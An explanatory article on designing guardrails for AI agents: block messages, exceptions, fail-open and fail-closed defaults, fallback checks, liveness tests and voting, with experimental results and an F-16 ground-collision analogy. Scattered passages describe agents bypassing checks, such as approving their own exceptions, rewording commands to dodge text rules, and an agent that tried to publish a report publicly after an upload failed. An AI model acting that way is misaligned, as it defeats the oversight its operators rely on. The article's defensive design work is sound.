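dcg gives the person a quick way to grant an exception. When it blocks a command, it can print a six-digit code, and the person types `dcg allow-once` followed by that code. The exception covers only the exact command that dcg blocked, in the same directory.

Despite its name, the exception lasts for 24 hours by default, and the agent can use it repeatedly. The `--single-use` option makes it expire after one use. A developer might approve `rm -rf ./src` in the morning to clear out a failed experiment, then write new code in the same folder, which the agent could delete that afternoon under the same exception. Single use would be the better default for deletions.

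If the developer expects to approve the same command again, a permanent exception with a written reason reflects that intent more accurately than a daily code. dcg can store these exceptions in the project's files, where colleagues can review them like any other change.

dcg treats the model as a different reader in OpenAI's Codex. Codex shows the model whatever dcg writes to standard error, so dcg includes the reason for the block but leaves out the commands for creating exceptions. This is sensible. An agent that reads "To allow this, run the following command" has been handed an instruction, and following instructions is what it is for. Leaving out the command doesn't lock anything, though, since an agent that can run shell commands may be able to run dcg as well.

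In one case, dcg's message does offer a way past the block. When dcg blocks a command that discards changes, the message suggests `dcg rebase-recover`, the short-lived permit mentioned earlier, for recovering from a failed rebase. An agent could presumably run this itself without waiting for a person, but then nobody has approved the command. The agent has only confirmed that it meant to run it, and an agent that has misread the situation will confirm that too.

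### Does the explanation help, or only the block?

A blocked agent may do better because the check stopped a mistake, because the message helped it recover, or both. To separate the two effects, an experiment needs to give some blocked agents a bare refusal and others an explanation.

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) compares block messages with and without an explanation. Its guard, LeanGuard, checks each tool call against a policy written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Five Qwen models, from very small to medium-sized, each attempted 278 tasks under three conditions. The tasks came from τ²-bench, in which an agent handles simulated customer service work by looking up records, changing orders or bookings and talking to a simulated customer. The first condition had no guard. In the second, LeanGuard blocked forbidden calls and told the agent only that the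 call had not run. In the third, it also returned the rules the call had broken and a hint such as "ask the customer to confirm the exchange".

| | No guard | Block only | Block with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden calls that ran | At least 33 | 0 | 0 |
| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Blocked calls | Not applicable | 983 | 719 |
| Denials followed by the same call, denied again | Not applicable | 30% | 22% |
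| Denied actions later carried out properly | Not applicable | 34 of 620 (5.5%) | 48 of 526 (9.1%) |

The block stopped every forbidden call with or without an explanation, so the explanation added no safety on this measure. But agents that received an explanation repeated themselves less, and they more often met the missing requirement and then carried out the action properly (p = 0.02).

The effect on completed tasks is less certain. Blocking alone lowered the completion rate by 3.8 percentage points, which is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.007). Adding feedback raised it by 2.0 points, but a difference that large would appear about one time in eight even if the message had no effect (p = 0.13). Two points is about 28 tasks, and only ten more of the completed tasks involved an action that the agent had recovered after a denial, so chance may account for much of the rest.

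Feedback also didn't help every model. The smallest model recovered five actions in each condition and repeated itself equally often, perhaps because it couldn't use the hint. The largest completed fewer tasks with feedback (71.2%) than with bare refusals (75.9%), but the drop was probably noise. In 35 of the 43 tasks it completed only with bare refusals, the agent in the feedback condition never had a call denied, so it never saw any feedback. Each agent attempted each task once per condition, and the simulated customers' behavior varied between runs.

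Verma, Prasun and Kumar (2026), in *RAIL Guard*, also separated the effect of blocking unsafe calls from the effect of letting the agent revise its plan, using 400 scenarios and four large commercial models. Without a guard, 10.6% of runs included an unsafe tool call. Checking calls before they ran reduced this to 7.7%, and letting the agent revise its plan after a block reduced it to 7.1%. That last reduction is about ten runs out of 1,600 and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.614). For GPT-5.3, the unsafe rate rose slightly when the agent could revise its plan, from 13.2% to 14.0%. The researchers work for the company that makes RAIL Guard, and they report task completion as about 71% in the text but 34–38% in a figure caption, so the completion figures need caution.

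They found a clearer benefit from feedback for written answers. They took 426 answers that had scored below 7 out of 10 on their own scale for responsible AI and gave models up to three attempts to improve them. Without feedback, 49.1% of the answers reached 7. When the model that had written the answer saw the evaluation, 60.3% did. But the average final score was almost the same, 6.72 without feedback and 6.71 with it, and some answers got worse. The same scale produced both the feedback and the final scores.

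### When blocking raises task success

Blocking made agents less successful in the LeanGuard experiment, but more successful in *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026). The main test in that paper ran gpt-4o-mini, an older, inexpensive model, on the airline tasks from τ²-bench. Four small checks, which fail open, compared each proposed change with the airline's database and rules, and rejected forbidden changes with a reason. Success rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with three times as many runs gave almost the same gain. With the newer gpt-5.2, success on the same tasks rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the researchers didn't repeat that test.

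The airline's software accepts any correctly formatted request. Without a check, an agent can cancel a ticket against the rules, get no error and report success. The booking is then wrong and the task has failed. Rejecting the request at least leaves the booking intact.

Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the block from that of the message, because every rejection came with a reason. Some of their tasks still give a clue. In one, the customer gives false information to get a cancellation, and the right outcome is presumably no cancellation. Agents with the checks handled this task correctly in 16 of 16 runs, while those without them did so in at most 1 of 16. A refusal without a reason might well have worked too, since the agent had nothing else to achieve. In another task, the agent had to find an allowed plan, and the reason it received wasn't enough.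 It kept getting the same rejection and failed all five times.

The type of task may explain the difference from LeanGuard as much as the message does. In τ²-bench's online shop, the software already refuses many forbidden changes, so an extra check adds less. Success there fell from 73.9% to 65.3% with LeanGuard's bare refusals. It also fell from 62.5% to 57.8% with a set of checks that Reddy and colleagues wrote for the shop, though that drop could be due to chance. In the airline tasks, LeanGuard's bare refusals lowered success by less than a point, and success was 2.4 points higher with feedback than with no guard.

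In a third experiment, *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had a model check each proposed tool call for invalid details, skipped steps and needless calls. If the model found a problem, it returned a correction such as "Missing required parameter user_id", and the agent could try again. After two failed retries, the system blocked the call and sent a person an alert with the full history of the attempt.

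They tested this on 580 scenarios. Without the guardrail, Claude Opus 4.5 passed 429 and failed 151. With it, the model passed 30 of the scenarios it had failed and failed only two of those it had passed. If the 30 new passes were just luck on a second attempt, more of the earlier passes should have become failures, so the improvement looks real.

The guardrail's corrections raised scores for all six models, by 2.8 to 7.7 points, but again no group got blocks without corrections. The message probably accounted for much of the improvement, because the most common failure was leaving out a necessary step, and an agent can't learn from a block alone which step it missed. The researchers also tried putting safety advice in the agent's general instructions beforehand, which changed the scores of the three strongest models by less than half a point. Advice may be more useful when it arrives with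 a specific mistake, though the two sets of advice also had different content. Most of the researchers work for Vectara, which sells an agent platform, and they used a single model to write the scenarios, run the guardrail and grade the results.

### Which corrections would have helped?

Sankar and colleagues sorted LeanGuard's 1,613 policy denials by what the agent would have had to do to put things right:

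| What the agent needed to do | Denials |
|---|---|
| Use one of its own tools, often after calling one on the customer's device | 534 |
| Take an earlier step, such as checking the customer's identity | 298 |
| Change a detail in the call | 252 |
| Nothing, because the action was already done | 191 |
| Get the customer's approval | 185 |
| Nothing, because the policy forbids the action | 153 |

In 344 cases (21%), there was nothing to fix. A message that always offers an alternative would send the agent looking for one that doesn't exist. When the action is already done or forbidden outright, a useful message tells the agent to stop trying and inform the customer. These cases come from customer service tasks, so the proportions for coding agents will differ, but the same categories apply. For example, a coding agent may try to delete a folder it has already deleted.

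LeanGuard stopped another 72 calls, about 4% of everything it stopped, because of faults in the software that connects it to the tasks. That is common enough that block messages should distinguish a verdict from a malfunction.

When a check denies a call because of a detail in it, the check can sometimes find a correction. The researchers wrote a search that tries small changes to a blocked call and proves that the policy would allow the result. It found a correction for 88 of the 252 denials, typically in 2 milliseconds. They ran it only on records of finished tasks, so no agent has received these suggestions.

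A permitted call may still be the wrong one. In 64 of the 88 cases, the change sent the refund to the customer's original payment method, which follows the policy but may not be what the customer asked for. In the coding examples, `rm -rf ./build` is a good suggestion only if the user wanted the build files deleted. A block message can suggest an allowed command, but the agent still has to check it against the user's request.

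The correction in a block message can also be wrong. In the experiment by Reddy and colleagues, the check on baggage changes rejected 42 calls, 40 of which were correct. For those 40, the agent received a specific, confident reason to abandon the right action. Success rose slightly when the researchers removed this check. In the online shop, a bug in the researchers' checks blocked some corrected calls that the shop's own software would have accepted, so agents that followed the advice were rejected again. A vague message leaves an agent free to doubt it, so having a correct rule matters more when the explanation is persuasive. A limit on repeated blocks is useful when the rule is wrong.

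### Does a precise message help an agent get around the rule?

If a block message reveals that the check looks for certain characters, an agent determined to finish its task may look for a way to do the same thing without them. Even an agent with no malicious intent might do this if it believes the block is a mistake, which for most guardrails is often true.

The easiest approach is to explain the harm and which actions need approval, instead of how the check detected the command. The sample message gives the agent a reason to leave `./src` alone and says that other ways of deleting it need approval too. It leaves out the text that triggered the rule, which a person who suspects a false block can get from `dcg explain`.

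Withholding the reason for a block also protects less than it appears to. dcg's rules are public, and its developers acknowledge that a model in Codex can bypass checks of this kind. If an agent can get past a rule by rewording its command, the rule is weak whether or not the message explains it.

A block message can explain some rules without weakening them. LeanGuard uses records that the agent can't edit to check who owns an order and whether the customer has confirmed a change. An agent that learns the rule still has to get the customer's confirmation, which is the rule's purpose. Similarly, a coding guardrail could allow a deletion only when Git reports no uncommitted changes. Explaining that rule encourages the agent to commit its work first.

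The experiments offer little direct evidence on evasion. A model that reviewed LeanGuard's transcripts flagged possible violations of the written policy in 6.5% of tasks with feedback and 5.6% with bare refusals. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.30), but the experiment can't rule out a small effect. Sankar and colleagues also tested LeanGuard against deliberate attacks, but only with feedback, so there is no comparison with bare refusals. Of the 289 attacks that succeeded, none involved a tool call that changed anything, and the harm was in what the agent wrote. That is encouraging, but the policy in those tests allowed almost no changes, and the agents' success on legitimate tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%.

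How much a block message should reveal therefore depends on the threat. dcg's developers assume a well-intentioned agent that makes mistakes, and a full explanation helps such an agent. An agent that reads email from strangers may be following instructions that an attacker put in a message. For that agent, a team could return a short refusal with a reference number and log the details for a human reviewer. The agent will then recover from fewer false blocks, so the short refusal makes most sense for the few actions, such as sending files outside the company, where a successful evasion would be hard to undo.

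## How can a check break without stopping work or leaving it unprotected?

A team can choose different defaults for different failures. When a check breaks, the agent's software can let harmless actions through and stop dangerous ones, or fall back to a simpler check. Running the check as a separate program limits the damage from a crash, regular tests reveal silent failures, and using several checks can keep some protection in place if one fails. Each design has drawbacks and fixes only some faults, so most teams will need more than one. The US Air Force combined several of these designs in a system that has kept about a dozen fighter jets from hitting the ground.

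### A default for each kind of action

A single default treats `ls` like `rm -rf ./src`. The alternative is to fail open for actions that are easy to undo and fail closed for the rest. A team might sort six commands like this:

| Command | Cost of a mistake | If there is no verdict |
|---|---|---|
| `ls` | None | Allow |
| `git commit -m "Fix login"` | Small, because the developer can undo it before sharing it | Allow |
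| `rm -rf ./build` | A few minutes to rebuild | Allow |
| `rm -rf ./src` | Any uncommitted work | Block |
| `git push` to a public repository | A leaked password stays leaked | Block |
| `python cleanup.py` | Unknown without reading the script | Block, or run in a sandbox |

The text of a command doesn't always show whether it is safe. A push that is routine when it goes to the team's private repository can be a leak when it goes to a public one. Anthropic has auto mode's classifier look up whether the destination is public, private or trusted, but a broken check can't do this. The team would have to keep a fixed list of trusted destinations or block every push until someone repairs the check.

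The sorting also has to happen outside the check, or it will fail when the check does. In Claude Code, a hook can have a condition such as `Bash(rm *)`, which limits it to matching commands, and Claude Code evaluates the condition before starting the hook. A team could set `onFailure: "block"` on a hook that covers only `rm` commands and leave the setting off a second hook that covers everything. If the hooks' script went missing, Claude Code would still run `ls` but would block `rm -rf ./src`.

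When Claude Code can't determine which commands a line of shell code would run, it starts the hook regardless of the hook's condition. If `onFailure` is set, a missing script would then block the most convoluted commands, which are also riskier.

This arrangement still relies on a list of known dangers, so `find ./src -delete` would get through. Anthropic calls the condition "best-effort" and recommends permission rules for anything the agent must never do. Listing the reversible commands and blocking the rest would be safer, as Saltzer and Schroeder's principle suggests. A small wrapper script could do that whenever the main check doesn't respond, though the team would then have to maintain both the list and the wrapper.

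A blocked agent may also try another way to finish the task. In one of Anthropic's own sessions, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode stopped it. If the classifier had been down, a default that blocked only the original command would not have stopped the second attempt.

Most work can continue when a broken check blocks only some calls. If it blocks 2% of calls, an agent running overnight would make about 50 calls, on average, before one was blocked. It could often leave that step until morning and work on something else.

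### Falling back to another check

A fallback is only useful if it doesn't share the fault that stopped the main check. Restoring yesterday's rules won't help if the program that reads them is missing.

| Fallback | Fault it can cover | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Try again | Brief network error | A short delay |
| Last working rules | Bad update or corrupt settings | The newest rules are missing |
| Simpler check | Timeout, or a command it can't parse | More misses |
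| Different model | Outage of the first model | Another service to pay for and test |
| A person | Any fault, if someone is there | Slow, and people miss things |

Cloudflare now falls back on its last working configuration where it can, and dcg falls back on its quick text search. Either is usually better than no check, but saved rules become less useful as they age. If a team added a rule this morning because an agent deleted a database last night, yesterday's rules would allow another deletion. A sensible design limits the age of the saved rules and alerts someone when the system starts using them.

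An attacker who can break the main check can force the agent's software to rely on the weaker one. For example, they could hide a deletion in a program too large for dcg to analyze, leaving only the text search to catch it. Irreversible actions should therefore stay blocked until the full check is working, even if the fallback finds nothing wrong.

Auto mode falls back to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. That rule counts blocks by a working classifier, but a similar rule would suit missing verdicts because it would separate brief faults from lasting ones. If a check fails at random on one call in 1,000, the chance that three given calls in a row all fail is one in a billion, so three missing verdicts in a row almost certainly mean a lasting fault, such as a missing `jq`. The session limit would catch intermittent faults, such as a server that drops every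 tenth request.

A tool could fail open on the first two missing verdicts, then stop and alert someone on the third. If one call in 10,000 is harmful, the chance of a harmful call among two unchecked calls is about 0.02%, compared with about 5% for the 500 unchecked calls in the overnight example. This is a good compromise for random faults, but a poor one if an attacker can cause the fault, since the attacker may need only one call.

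A team that falls back from a good classifier to ordinary permission prompts, which leave the decision to a person, may be replacing a strong check with a weak one. Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands.

### Containing a crash

A guardrail is safer as a separate program, like Claude Code's command hooks, because it can crash without crashing the agent. Anthropic also lets plugins register hooks as JavaScript functions that Claude Code calls in its own process. These can change the interface as well as react to events, but they are much less isolated, so a function stuck in an endless loop might freeze the agent.

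Running the check in a separate program isn't complete protection, because a runaway check can still use up the computer's memory. It also adds ways to fail, because the agent's software has to start the other program and read its reply, and even a greeting printed by a shell can corrupt that reply.

A check that depends on fewer other programs has fewer ways to break. dcg began as a Python script, and Darin Gordon later rewrote it in Rust for speed. The compiled Rust program also doesn't need Python or `jq` on the user's computer, which removes two common causes of a missing verdict.

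The check also needs a time limit, and the right limit depends on how long the check normally takes. According to *dcg (Destructive Command Guard)*, the tool spends less than 100 microseconds looking for signs of embedded code. If it finds any, extracting the code takes less than a millisecond and searching it takes less than five. The 50-millisecond limit on extraction is therefore more than 50 times the normal time. A timeout there probably means that either the computer is badly overloaded or the command is strange, and a strange command is a reason to block. If the limit were barely above the normal time, timeouts would be common and would give almost no information about the command.

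### Finding out that the check has broken

All of these designs depend on somebody eventually repairing the check. The agent's software should therefore log every missing verdict, since a check that has crashed can't do so itself. Each entry should include the time, the cause, the version of the check and whether the action ran. The software must record the result as "no verdict" rather than "allow". Gemini CLI's optional enforcer turns its errors into approvals, so a record of its results would make an outage look like a series of safe commands.

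A log of failures won't show a check that never started. For example, Anthropic explains that a hook meant to cover every tool on an MCP server named `memory` needs the pattern `mcp__memory__.*`. The shorter `mcp__memory` matches no tool, so the hook never runs and produces no error to record.

A liveness test can find this kind of fault. Someone regularly asks the agent to run a command that the check must block but that would do no harm if the check is broken. For dcg, `rm -rf ./no-such-folder` would work well, because dcg blocks it and it deletes nothing if the folder doesn't exist. The test should also include `ls`, which the check must allow, because a check that blocks everything would otherwise pass.

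The test has to go through the agent. Running the script by hand shows that the script works, but not that Claude Code calls it or interprets its exit code correctly. Another guardrail may block the test command and hide the fault, so the tester should confirm that the block message names the right hook.

How often to test depends on how many unchecked calls the team can accept. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 calls a day and the team tests the check every morning. A fault that starts at a random time leaves about 500 calls unchecked on average, which gives about a 5% chance of a harmful action per fault, as in the overnight example. Testing at the start of every 100-call session would cut that chance to about 0.5%.

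The shell's startup file is a good place for a warning that a hook has disappeared from the settings file, because a warning stored as another hook could disappear at the same time. A company can also put its hooks in Claude Code's managed settings, which administrators control. Users can add their own hooks, but they can't replace the managed ones through their own settings or turn them off with the setting that disables all other hooks.

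### Trying new rules in log-only mode

In log-only mode, a check records what a new rule would have blocked but lets the action go ahead. The team reads the results, corrects the rule and then lets it block. This prevents a bad rule from stopping everyone's work on its first day.

An agent that takes 1,000 actions a day would give the team 10,000 cases in ten working days. If the rule wouldn't have blocked any harmless action among them, its false-block rate is probably below 0.03%. The team would learn very little about misses from this trial, because perhaps one of the 10,000 actions would be harmful. To measure misses, the team should also run a set of known destructive commands through the check without executing them.

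The rule gives no protection for two weeks. That hardly matters if it's meant to stop an untidy but reversible command, but for a rule against deleting a production database, it may be better to start blocking at once and accept a few false blocks.

A rule in log-only mode can still cause harm by crashing the program that runs it. In Cloudflare's December outage, the test rules blocked nothing, but switching them off exposed a bug that made the proxy return errors. New rules therefore need the same isolation as old ones.

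A log-only rule should also have a deadline for deciding whether to enforce it, because otherwise it can become another warning that nobody reads.

### Several checks and a vote

If a team has more than one check, it also has to decide how many must object before an action stops. Suppose each check misses 1% of harmful actions and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones, and their errors are independent:

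| Rule | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 1% | 1% |
| One of two must block | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Two of two must block | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Two of three must block | 0.03% | 0.03% |

If either of two checks can stop an action, a harmful action gets through only when both miss it. If each check independently misses 1% of harmful actions, that happens 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01% of the time. But a harmless action now has two chances to be blocked. Requiring both checks to flag an action before it is stopped blocks fewer harmless actions but lets more harmful ones through.

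With three checks and a majority vote, at least two have to be wrong together. The chance of that is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03%

Both kinds of error fall to about a thirtieth of what they were.

When several Claude Code hooks are set on the same event, they run in parallel and any of them can deny the call, as in a one-of-two rule. Adding a second guard therefore reduces misses but increases false blocks. A majority vote needs an extra program to count the votes, and if that program fails, the whole arrangement fails.

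Voting also reduces missing verdicts. If each of three checks independently gives no verdict on one call in 1,000, at least two will be missing on only about three calls in a million. A 1,000-call session then has about a 0.3% chance of including a call where no majority is possible, compared with a 63% chance that a single check fails at least once. When only one check is missing, the other two will agree on about 98% of actions. The designer still has to choose a default for the remaining 2%.

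These numbers depend almost entirely on the checks making mistakes independently. Three copies of one model learned from the same data, so they will tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose half of each check's misses are shared by all three, so that 0.5% of harmful actions get past every check. A majority vote would then miss about 0.51% of harmful actions, 17 times the figure for independent checks. Different models from the same provider may avoid some shared mistakes, but one outage or expired account can disable them all. And if a bug cuts off the end of a long command before any check reads it, all three can give the same wrong answer.

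Even a person and a model aren't fully independent checks. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers rejected about 15% of the dangerous commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% (6 of 116) of those it allowed. Presumably some dangerous commands look harmless to both.

A better combination would use checks that work in different ways, such as a rule-based guard, a classifier and a sandbox that limits which files the agent can change. The sandbox can stop a command from deleting something outside the project without interpreting the command. However, the team has to maintain three systems, and the agent may have to wait for the slowest.

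### Ground-collision avoidance on the F-16

Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they lose consciousness in a hard turn, lose track of which way is up, or focus too long on something else. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control for a few seconds and pulls the jet away from the ground.

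The Air Force had tried warnings first. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations* (Griffin, Turner and colleagues, 2012) gives two reasons the warnings weren't enough. A warning has to come early enough for the pilot to react, so it often sounded when there was no real danger, and pilots learned to ignore it. An unconscious pilot also couldn't respond at all.

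The engineers gave Auto GCAS three requirements, in order of priority:

1. **Do no harm.** The system must not cause an accident.
2. **Do not interfere.** It must not keep the pilot from carrying out the mission. Some descriptions call this "do not impede".
3. **Prevent collisions.** It must keep the aircraft from hitting the ground.

Preventing collisions is the system's lowest priority, even though it is the reason the system exists. If an attempt to prevent one might harm the aircraft or interfere with the mission, the system is "forced into an inactive state", as Griffin and colleagues put it. The FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, which describes an effort to build open-source versions, gives a practical reason not to interfere with the mission. Pilots will turn off a system that constantly interferes, and they then lose its protection.

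To decide when to act, Auto GCAS repeats a short calculation throughout the flight:

1. It uses GPS to find the jet's position on a stored map of ground elevations.
2. It scans the map ahead, usually in a fan shape that bends into a turn. It divides this area into strips and keeps the highest point in each, which gives a side view of the terrain.
3. It predicts the path the jet would follow if the recovery began now. The recovery is a roll to wings-level and then a pull-up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity.
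4. If any part of that path touches the terrain, it starts the recovery.

The system tests the escape path rather than the jet's current course, so it can wait until almost the last moment. By then, a pilot who is flying low on purpose will normally have pulled up. LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024) note in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Certification Roadmap*, a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, that high-g recoveries (strong pull-ups) let military jets get closer to the ground before the system has to act, which minimizes unnecessary activations.

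### What Auto GCAS does when its data are doubtful

Auto GCAS can run its map and prediction software on ordinary aircraft computers with no backup, but the part that moves the controls has to run on the flight control computer, which has redundant channels. Monitors on that computer check whether the other components are working and whether an automatic recovery would be safe. For example, the system stays inactive if it can't verify which way up the aircraft is, because a pull-up while upside down would fly the jet into the ground.

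For older F-16s with analog flight controls, engineers designed an upgrade that isolates the new system. The existing computer had four redundant branches, each with an empty slot. The engineers put a digital processor in each slot and left the circuits that keep the jet stable unchanged.

For small civilian aircraft, LeClair and colleagues propose sending the collision-avoidance system's commands through a separate autopilot, which moves the controls only at its normal rates whatever command it receives. A single fault would then do less damage, and the pilot could disconnect the system. They also recommend that the system still act at extreme speeds or bank angles, even if the recovery is less likely to work. The system has reason to stay inactive when its data are doubtful, but not when the situation is unusual, because that is when the pilot most needs help. Likewise, an agent's guardrail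 can stay inactive when `jq` is missing but still check a strange command.

Auto GCAS therefore fails open, and the pilot keeps flying. This example only partly supports fail-open guardrails, because Auto GCAS can crash the aircraft when it acts on bad data, whereas a command guard that wrongly refuses `rm -rf ./src` leaves the files where they are. "Do no harm" is a strong reason for a check not to intervene when intervening is dangerous, as when a guard blocks the rollback that would end an outage, but a much weaker reason when intervening only causes a delay.

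### The record of aircraft saved

Lockheed Martin credits Auto GCAS with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots since late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, which may be an older count. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli business still gave at least 12 F-16s and 13 pilots in December 2026, when she announced that Israel's F-16s would get the system.

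Deciding what counts as a save takes some judgment. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* describes three incidents between 2016 and 2021 involving the F-22, which has a version that works differently. The Air Force Safety Center counts all three as saves, while Lockheed Martin is sure of only one. Still, a dozen recovered F-16s are good evidence that a check can be useful even when preventing accidents is a lower priority than staying out of the way.

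The number of saves doesn't show how often the system was inactive when a pilot needed it. FAA VAIL Project claims that the F-16 has had no crashes of this kind since the Air Force installed Auto GCAS. But *United States Air Force Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* (2021) records that an F-16C crashed into a Michigan forest on the night of December 8, 2020. Whether this crash contradicts the claim depends on whether the jet had a working Auto GCAS and how one classifies the crash.

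A May 2023 F-16 crash in South Korea shows more clearly how Auto GCAS depends on the rest of the aircraft. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the jet partly lost electrical power 11 seconds after takeoff. In less than 30 seconds, systems including its inertial navigation and Auto GCAS began to fail. The U.S. Air Force investigation found that the pilot's horizon instruments then disagreed, and he became disoriented and descended until it was too late to recover. He ejected safely at 710 feet.

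Auto GCAS is meant to rescue disoriented pilots, but here one electrical fault both disoriented the pilot and disabled the system. Similarly, if an agent's classifier and the alert that reports its failure depend on the same network connection, losing that connection could disable both.
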